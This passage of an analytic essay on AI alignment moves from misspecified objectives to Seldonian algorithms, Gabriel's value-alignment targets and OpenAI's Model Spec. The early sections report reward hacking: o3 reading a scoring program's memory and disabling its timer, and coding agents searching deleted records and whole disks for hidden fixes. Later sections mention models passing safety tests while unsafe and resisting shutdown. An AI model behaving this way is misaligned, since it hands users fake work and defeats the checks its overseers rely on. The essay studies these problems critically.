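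| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these targets would have seemed reasonable to a developer, and the differences in the middle columns are fairly small, but the choice of target nearly doubled the share of black patients.

Doctors made the final decisions for most patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses 26.9 percent.

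The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to replace cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. The company had not yet deployed a new version when the paper was published.

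Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the fault. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that identified cost as the biased target using records from only 1,024 patients. But the tool compared cost with other targets in the data, so it would be less useful to an insurer that had only bills.

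### Reward hacking in a game and in a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race.

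The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. In terms of the earlier example, P (the score) rose above the human level while U (finishing the race) was zero.

Language models now do something similar in programming tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that measured the running time. The result seemed correct and almost instantaneous.

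METR found such behaviour in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder. People attempting the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

The boat agent had no concept of a race, but o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

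Reward hacking seems to come from training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, in a setting that allowed cheating, and tested them on different programming problems. One model's rate of reward hacking rose from 3 to 38 percent.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that newer models try to cheat even when they can't succeed. Gui gave coding models 20 difficult repair tasks from Linux and two other open-source projects, after removing every copy of the solutions and cutting off internet access. Nearly every model looked for the solution anyway. Typically a model made an honest attempt, got stuck and searched the project's history for the later fix. Some went on to examine deleted records or search the whole disk. Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Gui's most serious class includes listing the installed software,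 but a programmer might do that for honest reasons, especially since one of the tasks was to repair a software package.

### Similarities and differences between the cases

| | Health-care software | Boat agent | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | Care for the sickest patients | Finishing the race | A fast program that works |
| P | Future cost | Points in the game | Result of an automatic test |
| Who chose P | The manufacturer, following industry practice | The game's makers, then OpenAI | METR for the test, OpenAI for the rewards in training |
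| Search for loopholes | None | By trial and error | By reading and altering the scoring program |
| Who was harmed | Black patients | Nobody | Potentially the user, who receives a useless program |

All three fit the definition of a misspecified objective. People wanted one thing, measured another, and built a system that did well on the measure at the expense of what they wanted. The recommended fixes are also similar. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. METR suggests fixing the scoring program instead of punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because punishment could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

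The greatest difference is that an agent can search for new loopholes. The gap between cost and need existed in American medicine before anyone wrote the software, and longer training would not have widened it. If OpenAI had removed the targets from the lagoon, however, the boat might have found another loophole, and a more capable agent could find more. Correcting the objective once can therefore fix much of the problem in the hospital, but an agent may need many corrections.

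The victims differ too. A user who asks o3 for a program and receives a fake has good reason to complain, and METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign. Black patients could not see how their scores affected the queue, and the hospital had less reason to look for a problem, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Reward hacking can also hurt outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the solutions to a security test.

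The shared description is useful because it helps both groups of researchers focus on the choice of target. But an expert on one kind of case might easily miss the other, since comparing illness rates by race would not reveal that a program had copied its answer, nor would reading a model's record for signs of cheating show that black patients receive less care.

### A limit on unwanted behaviour

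An objective can also harm a group even when the data measure exactly what people want. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, showed this with invented job applicants from two groups of equal size. True aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and each applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise with the same spread as aptitude within each group. The straight line with the smallest squared error predicts that an applicant's aptitude is two-thirds of their résumé score.

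The average applicant in group A therefore gets a prediction of 0.67, which is 0.33 too low. The average applicant in group B gets −0.67, which is 0.33 too high. The line thus gives group B an advantage of 0.67 points, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. The cause is the objective, which is to minimise overall error regardless of how the errors fall on each group. The data are not biased or unbalanced, and more data would not help. Hiding the applicants' group would not help either, since the line never uses it.

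A programmer could add a penalty for unequal errors, but would have to decide how heavily to weigh it against accuracy. The programmer could instead allow only fair solutions, but may not know in advance which solutions are fair. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed a third approach, intended to prevent both discrimination and physical danger. They called algorithms that follow this approach "Seldonian", after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

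Ordinary machine learning looks for the solution with the highest value of some objective f. The designer of a Seldonian algorithm looks for an algorithm a that makes f as high as possible subject to

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, and a(D) is the solution that the algorithm produces from them, such as a formula for predicting grades. The user supplies g, a measure of unwanted behaviour that is zero or less when the behaviour is acceptable. To allow a difference of up to 0.05 between men's and women's average errors, the user sets g to the size of the actual difference minus 0.05. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of failure. If δ is 0.05 and many people each ran the algorithm on data they had collected themselves, at most 5 percent of them would get an unacceptable solution. The guarantee does not mean that 95 percent of individual decisions will be fair.

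University of Massachusetts' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the group that developed the method, describes a basic version:

1. Divide the data into two parts, the candidate data and the safety data.
2. Use only the candidate data to find the solution with the best performance among those likely to pass the safety test. This step is candidate selection.
3. Measure g for that one solution on the safety data, and calculate a cautious upper limit for its true value. If the limit is zero or less, return the solution. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

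The upper limit in the safety test is the average of the m measurements of g plus t × s/√m, where s is their standard deviation and t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on δ. Suppose the average is −0.04, s is 0.2 and δ is 0.05. With 400 measurements, the limit is about −0.02, so the solution passes. With the same average but only 25 measurements, the limit is about +0.03, and the algorithm returns no solution.

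Candidate selection tries many solutions on the same data, so one of them may look acceptable by luck. The tutorial compensates by doubling the margin at that stage, which it calls "a hack". The guarantee does not depend on this adjustment or on how the algorithm chooses its candidate, because the safety data are not used in the choice. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) found the same for a related design. A poor selection method only causes more candidates to fail.

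This separation also defends against reward hacking, since an optimiser can't adapt a solution to data it can't access. The defence relies on people keeping the safety data out of reach. The optimiser in the tutorial only adjusts numbers and had no way to search for the data, whereas o3 read the answer from the scoring program's memory. A user can also defeat the test by repeating it with different solutions until one passes. If each of 20 unacceptable solutions has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

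### Grades and insulin

In their first experiment, Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grades in the first three semesters at university from nine entrance exams. A university could use such predictions to sort applications. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to the University of Massachusetts. Two Seldonian versions were required to keep the difference within 0.05 with 95 percent probability, and they did so while always returning a solution. The 95 percent figure is approximate because these versions assume that averages follow a normal distribution.

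They also predicted whether each student's grades would be above 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. The user could type in a definition, such as a maximum difference between the rates at which the algorithm wrongly rejects men and women. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five definitions, while two leading fairness methods each violated at least one. With a reasonable amount of data, the Seldonian algorithms lost little accuracy.

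The diabetes experiment concerned a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can make it dangerously low and cause confusion, coma or death. The algorithm had to improve the calculator's settings using records of previous days. In the simplest form of the constraint, a researcher marks the days on which blood sugar fell too low, and g is the share of such days under the new settings minus the share under the old ones. The researcher has to recognise a bad day but doesn't need to know which settings cause it. The experiment used a graded measure instead, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels.

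In 200 trials on a detailed simulation of human metabolism, the Seldonian algorithm never chose settings that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the original settings with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often chose settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective included a penalty for it. The standard algorithm picked whichever settings looked best in limited data, with no required check on how uncertain those estimates were. The experiment supports using a constraint, but the patients were simulated, and Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on people.

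The same procedure therefore handled a discrimination problem and a physical safety problem, with only the measure g and the learning task changed. *Seldonian Toolkit*, a later paper by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, also covers both, offering software engineers a package for "safe and fair machine learning". Hoag worked at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the other four authors at the University of Massachusetts.

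### What the guarantee depends on

Someone still has to define g, the measure of unwanted behaviour. Thomas and colleagues say that their method does not give machines human values or prevent behaviour that the user never considered. It also might not have prevented the bias in the hospital's algorithm. If the hospital had defined g as the difference between black and white patients' costs at the same score, the algorithm might well have passed, because those costs differed by only 3 percent at the median score and 4 percent in the top 5 percent. The measure of unwanted behaviour can be a bad proxy in the same way as the objective, and the hospital would still have needed someone to think of counting illnesses.

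Writing g for a coding agent is even harder. Gui had to decide, for example, that reproducing a solution remembered from training was honest, but that searching for it in deleted records was not. METR's two automatic methods for detecting cheating flagged many innocent runs, and each missed cheating that the other found. A constraint based on such a detector would limit how often the detector raises an alarm, which is not the same as how often the model cheats.

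The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the data. If a university starts to recruit from different schools, the old limit on unfairness may no longer hold. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes an extension by Giguere and colleagues for populations whose make-up changes. The user must know the future proportions of each group, or a range for them. The algorithm then returns a model only if it is likely to be fair under those conditions. The extension does not cover other kinds of change.

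A capable AI system can behave differently after a test than it did during it. Gui found that some models recognised that they were in a sandboxed benchmark and tried to cheat anyway. But a model capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn could pass the safety test without being safe.

Rare disasters are also difficult to handle because the safety test needs enough data to rule them out. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. That is feasible in a simulation of blood sugar, provided the simulation is accurate. Nobody can collect such data on catastrophes that a future system might cause, so this kind of evidence is much more useful for the failures studied by people who focus on near-term AI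 than for the ones Bostrom describes.

A user may ask for several kinds of fairness that conflict. Suppose 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women who apply to a college are qualified, meaning that they will earn grades above 3.0. The admissions office wants its software to select the same share of each sex. It also wants qualified men and women to have the same chance of selection, T, and unqualified men and women to have the same chance, F. The software then selects 0.6T + 0.4F of the men and 0.4T + 0.6F of the women. These shares are equal only if T equals F, so the software can meet all the requirements only if it selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

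A lottery would meet all the office's conditions. If the office also insists on useful predictions, the best the algorithm can do is return "No Solution Found". That is more transparent than breaking a condition without notice, but the office still has to decide which condition to give up, and the applicants may disagree with its choice.

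## Value alignment as a shared question for philosophers and engineers

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. For every system, someone has to decide which values and whose. An admissions office that wants two incompatible kinds of fairness, for example, has to give one up, and better software cannot settle which. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divided the task into a technical part, making a system reliably follow a principle, and a normative part, choosing the principle.

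### Training methods and moral theories

Gabriel doubted what he called the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers could solve the technical part of alignment first and load in whatever values people choose later. He concentrated on reinforcement learning, which aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. This closely resembles the aim of act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In theory, an engineer could replace "reward" with "happiness" and keep the rest of the design.

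Other moral theories fit less well. Some require only that everyone has enough of certain goods, so a system that always seeks more would have the wrong goal. Rights are even harder to build in, because a right can forbid an action however much good it would do. Suppose a hospital's AI could improve treatment for many patients by sharing one patient's records without consent. A system that adds up benefits will share the records once the total is large enough, but a right to privacy should prevent this however large the total is. Programmers can add constraints, but Gabriel noted that the most promising method required them to specify every constraint in advance, and even then systems tended to satisfy the constraints only approximately.

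An engineer who picks a training method may make some moral theories easier to implement than others. Moral questions also affect the engineering. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing principles by using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's values from their behaviour. Gabriel replied that they would still have to decide whose behaviour to use, and whether to leave out plainly unethical people. Even perfect data about behaviour would not settle how people ought to act.

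This shows that the two parts of alignment influence each other, but not that any particular value is impossible to build in. Gabriel still thought engineers should aim for systems compatible with many values, but he argued that this would take effort.

### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguished six targets for AI alignment, though researchers write about aligning AI with instructions, intentions, preferences or values as if these were much the same. If a man worried about a changing mole told an AI assistant, "Get me the earliest appointment with a skin specialist," each of the six targets would lead to a different booking.

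| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Books a slot tomorrow at a clinic 900 kilometres away |
| Expressed intentions | Books Thursday at 8 a.m. at a clinic nearby |
| Revealed preferences | Books an afternoon next month, because he usually cancels early appointments and postpones the rest |
| Informed preferences | Books a date after his holiday, because he would still want to travel first if he knew the risk |
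| Interests | Exaggerates his symptoms to get an urgent slot on Friday at a hospital that can remove the mole |
| Values | Books Monday at the same hospital, the earliest slot he can get without taking a sicker patient's place |

Few people defend building AI that obeys instructions literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that. Following the user's intentions is much better, and Gabriel thought researchers were right to work on it. But a system that acts faster than people can direct it will face situations its user never considered, and some users intend harm.

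Revealed preferences are the ones people show through their behaviour, so they have the advantage that a system can observe them. Gabriel criticised this target in the most detail. The same behaviour fits many preferences. A man may cancel early appointments because he works in the mornings or because he is afraid of the diagnosis, and nobody can tell which from his diary. Behaviour also reveals little about what people prefer in rare situations such as emergencies, where a mistake could matter most.

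Even accurate knowledge of someone's preferences would not settle what an assistant should do. People want things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept having little. An assistant that learned from their preferences would keep seeking little for them, much as the hospital software in the previous section treated low spending as low need.

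Informed preferences are those a person would have if they had full information and reasoned well. Following them avoids some mistakes, but the man in the example could understand the danger perfectly and still put his holiday first. Gabriel cited David Hume's view that information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational person would also choose worthwhile goals, but they disagree about which goals are worthwhile.

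People disagree less about interests, since most agree that health, shelter and education are good for a person. However, a person isn't entitled to everything that is in their interest. The Friday appointment would be best for the man, but he has no right to lie to get it. A target based on interests also leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether the interests of animals and future people count.

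Gabriel preferred aligning AI with values, which in practice means people's beliefs about value, so engineers would not have to wait for philosophers to settle whether objective moral facts exist. A moral principle can also combine the other alignment targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant designed around it would follow a patient's intentions unless they threatened another patient.

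### Fair principles instead of the true morality

Reasonable people also differ widely on which values AI should be aligned with. One person might want AI to give priority to the worst-off, while another might want it to be compassionate and wise. Someone influenced by Ubuntu, a tradition in African philosophy, might want it to protect the relationships between people.

Gabriel argued against trying to align machines by discovering the correct moral theory and programming it into them. He thought it very unlikely that any existing theory contains the whole truth, because each of the main Western candidates either has conclusions that most people find hard to accept or leaves too much undecided. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because even someone who found the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact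 of reasonable pluralism. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination.

Gabriel concluded that people should look for principles that are fair to those who disagree. He described alignment as a "political not metaphysical" problem.

This approach still depends on the moral premise that people are free and equal. Someone who rejects equality has no obvious reason to accept a procedure based on it. A fair procedure can also produce a bad result. Gabriel acknowledged that past societies accepted serious injustices, and warned against tying AI too closely to present morality. That warning is hard to reconcile with seeking principles that people now widely endorse, unless they can revise those principles later.

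### Human rights as an overlapping consensus

Rawls faced a similar problem with the state, whose laws bind people of different religions and people with no religion. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral doctrines endorse the same principles for their own reasons. Stix and Maas's incompletely theorized agreement is usually narrower because it concerns a particular decision.

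Gabriel's first approach was to align AI with principles that have this kind of support. Critics of American parole software had already appealed to their country's principles of justice, but Gabriel doubted that national principles would be enough. Some societies support oppressive practices, and even decent societies conflict over what is right. Advanced AI, like the internet, may also be hard to divide along national borders.

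He saw human rights as a candidate for a global consensus. One person may support a right to protection from violence because they believe human life is sacred, and another because such rights have reduced suffering. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

The main difficulty is that the most widely accepted rights give the least guidance. Most people accept negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, but these only rule out actions. They would stop an assistant from helping with a murder, but would not help a hospital decide who gets its last appointment. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, offer more guidance but have much less support. Human rights law also deals mainly with how states treat individuals, so someone would have to work out what it requires of a machine.

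Published lists of AI principles have a similar weakness. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents in 2019 and found agreement on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but the meanings of these words varied between documents. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in the discussion. Gabriel thought it was too early to call this a consensus.

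### Choice behind a veil of ignorance

Gabriel's second route uses Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Since they can't favour themselves, the principles they choose should be fair.

Gabriel thought people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He was less sure about two further principles. People might want to keep opportunities for human control, because they would value their own freedom whoever they turned out to be. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of that principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people.

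The main difficulty with this route is that people would need to know what they were choosing principles for. They might want one set of rules for a personal assistant and another for a system that runs public welfare, and nobody knows which forms advanced AI will take. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) points out that critics also doubt anyone can set aside their identity and experience in this way.

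Researchers studying present systems had already used the idea. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) proposed judging automated decisions, in areas such as lending and policing, by the welfare and risk that a person behind the veil would expect from them. A lender can make this comparison numerically, even though the veil is hypothetical.

### Experiments with an AI assistant

Philosophers disagree about what people behind the veil of ignorance would choose. Suppose four people harvest trees in fields of different quality, and an AI assistant can help either the two with the poorest fields or the two with the richest, where it would collect more trees.

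| Field | Trees without help | Trees if the AI helps the worst-off | Trees if the AI collects as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Average | 16.25 | 18.75 | 22.5 |

Rawls predicted that people would protect themselves against the worst position by having the AI help the worst-off, which guarantees everyone at least 11 trees. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the average and accept the chance of ending up with only 5 trees.

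Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested this with a similar harvesting task in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four and chose one of two principles for the AI. Some knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind the veil and found out afterwards. Participants expected a bonus for each tree in their own field. The other three players were computer programs, but participants in every study except the fourth believed they were people.

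The results below are odds ratios for choosing to help the worst-off. A ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to do so than people who knew their position. For example, if half of those who knew their position chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent of those behind the veil did so.

| Study | Recruited | Design | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
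|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task, with written descriptions and charts | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | The names "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the written descriptions | No significant effect (P = 0.21) |

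Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. The two large studies give the best estimates of the effect, which is clear but much smaller than the first study suggested.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choices. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new random position and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now gain more from the other principle. Of these, 66 percent of the veil group kept to their original choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a selfish reason to switch, only 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others kept to theirs. The veil therefore made people more likely to stand by a choice to help the worst-off,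 but not a choice to maximise the harvest. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to their choice.

When participants explained their choices, those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 percent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 percent for political views. This is evidence against the theory that the veil works mainly by making people cautious. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and some may have called their choice fair when they had made it for other reasons.

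The fifth study is the hardest to reconcile with the proposal. Participants saw the same charts without the words "most disadvantaged", and the veil had no significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues think people need a principle described in words to reason morally about it. The omitted words might also have nudged participants towards the worst-off when they were included, and a small study can't rule out a modest effect either way.

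The experiments also hid much less than Rawls's veil does. Participants didn't know which field they would get, but they knew their religion, politics and moral beliefs. They could choose only between two extremes, although many people in earlier experiments by other researchers preferred a compromise that guarantees a minimum and then maximises the total. The results are good evidence that hiding people's positions makes them more generous in a simple game, but weaker evidence that people with opposed moral outlooks would agree on rules for a powerful AI.

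### Adding up people's views

Social choice theory, Gabriel's third route, studies how to turn many individual opinions into one collective decision without requiring people to agree. In one version, an AI system would collect people's preferences or moral views and continuously combine them.

The main difficulty is that fair rules for combining views can give incoherent results. For example, three people might vote on what an assistant should do when a user asks for help with something legal but dangerous.

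| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help | Help with a warning | Refuse |
| 2 | Help with a warning | Refuse | Help |
| 3 | Refuse | Help | Help with a warning |

Two of the three prefer helping to helping with a warning, and two prefer helping with a warning to refusing. But two also prefer refusing to helping, so whatever the assistant does, a majority would rather it did something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking breaks at least one condition that seems reasonable.

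The views themselves may also be objectionable. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) cites the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save. Participants in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. A system that added up such answers would adopt this bias.

A democratic version would have people debate and vote on general principles instead of leaving a machine to combine their preferences. Gabriel thought an important advantage of a vote was that it can give principles legitimacy, because people have endorsed them, whereas the veil of ignorance only shows what people might choose. But someone would still have to decide whether individuals or states vote, and by what rules, and a vote on those questions would need rules of its own. Gabriel thought people would have to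 settle for an imperfect procedure, and suggested that they could combine his three routes.

### Credit scores and superintelligence

Gabriel and Ghazavi connect fairness research with research on advanced AI through the question of who decides. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will default. The model increases profits, but its data came from a period of discrimination, and it rejects too many reliable applicants from poor neighbourhoods. It is aligned with the bank's intentions but treats applicants unfairly. Gabriel and Ghazavi call this "social value misalignment" and apply the term to biased systems for credit, health care and education.

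If a far more capable system perfectly carried out the intentions of a single company or government, its engineers would have solved a very hard technical problem, but everyone else would have to live with goals they had no part in choosing. The fault, as with the bank's model, would lie in the choice of whose intentions count.

Gabriel and Ghazavi observed that technical research mostly considered one person directing one system, while the fairness community already dealt with systems that affect many people. Safety researchers could learn from the fairness community's experience, including its methods for consulting those affected. Fairness work could also benefit from technical research, because a regulator who wants a fair credit model needs technical methods to make the model follow the chosen principle.

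The similarity has limits. A rejected applicant can try another bank, and legislators can change lending law, but if nobody could correct a very capable system, the first choice of its values might be permanent. A credit model also has no plans, whereas Bostrom and Russell argue that an advanced system with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. The two camps therefore share the question of whose values a system should follow, but whether the system would resist correction is still mainly a question about advanced AI.

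### Claims of different strength

In later work with the philosopher Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel criticised two popular views, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that neither gives enough guidance when a system serves several parties. If a landlord uses an AI system to handle repairs, the landlord may want the cheapest repair and the tenant the quickest. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle which of them to help. Gabriel also argues in the talk that both views have the wrong kind of justification. He and Keeling instead understand alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims.

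*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* develops a similar idea for decisions by algorithm. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and it recommends some randomness. Suppose two patients need the only available treatment and one has a claim three times as strong. A weighted lottery would give that patient a 75 percent chance and the other 25. A ranking would always favor the stronger claim, and if every hospital used the same ranking, the other patient would be refused everywhere. But a quarter of the time, the lottery would give the treatment to the patient who needs it less. This seems acceptable when the claims are close, but much less so when one patient will die without treatment and the other will only be uncomfortable.

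In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, which judges actions by what people would agree to but allows shortcuts when full deliberation would take too much effort. They suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could help people find principles for AI and help AI systems apply moral reasoning efficiently.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

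Companies have had to choose an alignment target without waiting for philosophers to agree. OpenAI describes its choice in a public document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions.

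| Gabriel's target | Its place in the October 2026 Model Spec |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A chain of command determines which instructions apply, but models should not follow them only literally |
| Expressed intentions | The foundation of the whole approach |
| Revealed preferences | Models may use memories and earlier conversations as evidence of what someone wants |
| Informed preferences | Models may point out what a user might want on reflection, but should not act as if the user had already decided |
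| Interests | Models should consider harm and the circumstances of people affected, but leave users to make their own choices |
| Values | Models must respect firm boundaries that OpenAI sets |

The most interesting part is the treatment of informed preferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention this, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would risk paternalism. In the case of the mole, a model that followed the Spec would presumably explain the danger of waiting, without exaggerating the man's symptoms, and then let him choose his date.

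The Spec is close to the structure Gabriel recommended, in which people direct a system within moral limits. They differ most in who sets the limits. Gabriel wanted principles that people with different beliefs could endorse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. People who are affected but don't use the product, such as the other patients waiting for an appointment, are outside this chain of command, although models should take harm to them into account.

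The five values also have the weakness Gabriel found in earlier lists of principles. Mowshowitz thinks few people would disagree with any of them, but notes that they often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases.

### Power over the systems

Some critics think the search for principles directs attention away from the companies that build AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the field for focusing narrowly on technical matters such as reward functions and for portraying AI as a danger to be controlled. Citing Gebru and Torres, it argues that this framing helps developers evade accountability. A company can present a biased product as an unsolved research problem when it could have chosen not to release the product.

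This criticism does not easily apply to Gabriel, who asks who has the right to choose AI's values, worries about domination and notes that companies wrote many of the existing principles. But he doesn't offer a way to make a company accept the result of a fair procedure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that justice usually requires institutions, accountability and remedies as well as declarations. For example, a rejected borrower needs a way to appeal even if the bank chose its principles carefully.

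Companies also have interests of their own. One goal in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. That is a normal aim for a business, but people behind a veil of ignorance would have little reason to choose it for its own sake.

Rawls's theory may not apply to AI companies. He meant his principles for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over what that structure includes. Some philosophers limit it to institutions that can coerce people by law, which would leave out private corporations. If they are right, Gabriel needs a separate argument for holding an AI company to principles designed for states, perhaps that AI already influences who gets loans, jobs and medical care.

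This objection shows that principles are not enough, but they are still useful. A regulator with the power to inspect a credit model needs a standard to judge it by, and critics who call the model unjust already rely on one.

### From chosen values to actual behaviour

Even if everyone agreed on the right values and a company sincerely adopted them, its AI systems might not behave accordingly. OpenAI acknowledges in the new Spec, as it did in the 2025 version, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), users can find out how well the models comply only by trying them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that the company is looking for new training methods to help models internalise the principles.

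Gabriel and Ghazavi describe Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any aim. If Bostrom is right, we can't expect a system to become good just by becoming more capable, because it might understand human morality perfectly and still pursue something else. Gabriel and Ghazavi also review possible remedies. Russell proposes systems that stay uncertain about their true goal, which would give them a reason to consult people and let people switch them off. Other researchers would break difficult judgements into smaller ones that people can check, or have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

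These remedies are technical, and moral philosophy can't replace them. Gabriel would agree, since he set out to study only the normative part. But the objection weakens the case for common ground a little, because people could agree on every value and still have no way to build those values into a machine.

It also gives philosophers a reason to consider how easy a principle is to test. To check that an assistant never lies on booking forms, an engineer can compare the forms with the facts. To check that it gives priority to the worst-off, the engineer first has to measure who is worst off, and a poor measure could repeat the hospital's mistake of ranking patients by their bills. If companies adopt only the principles they can test, the available methods will again influence which values AI follows.

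## Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Gabriel looked for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas thought near-term and long-term researchers could cooperate without agreeing on principles. In *Bridging the gap*, they proposed that the two camps support the same laws and standards and set aside the question of why. They took the idea from Cass Sunstein, who used it to explain how people who disagree about basic values can still run a legal system together.

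### Sunstein's agreements on particulars

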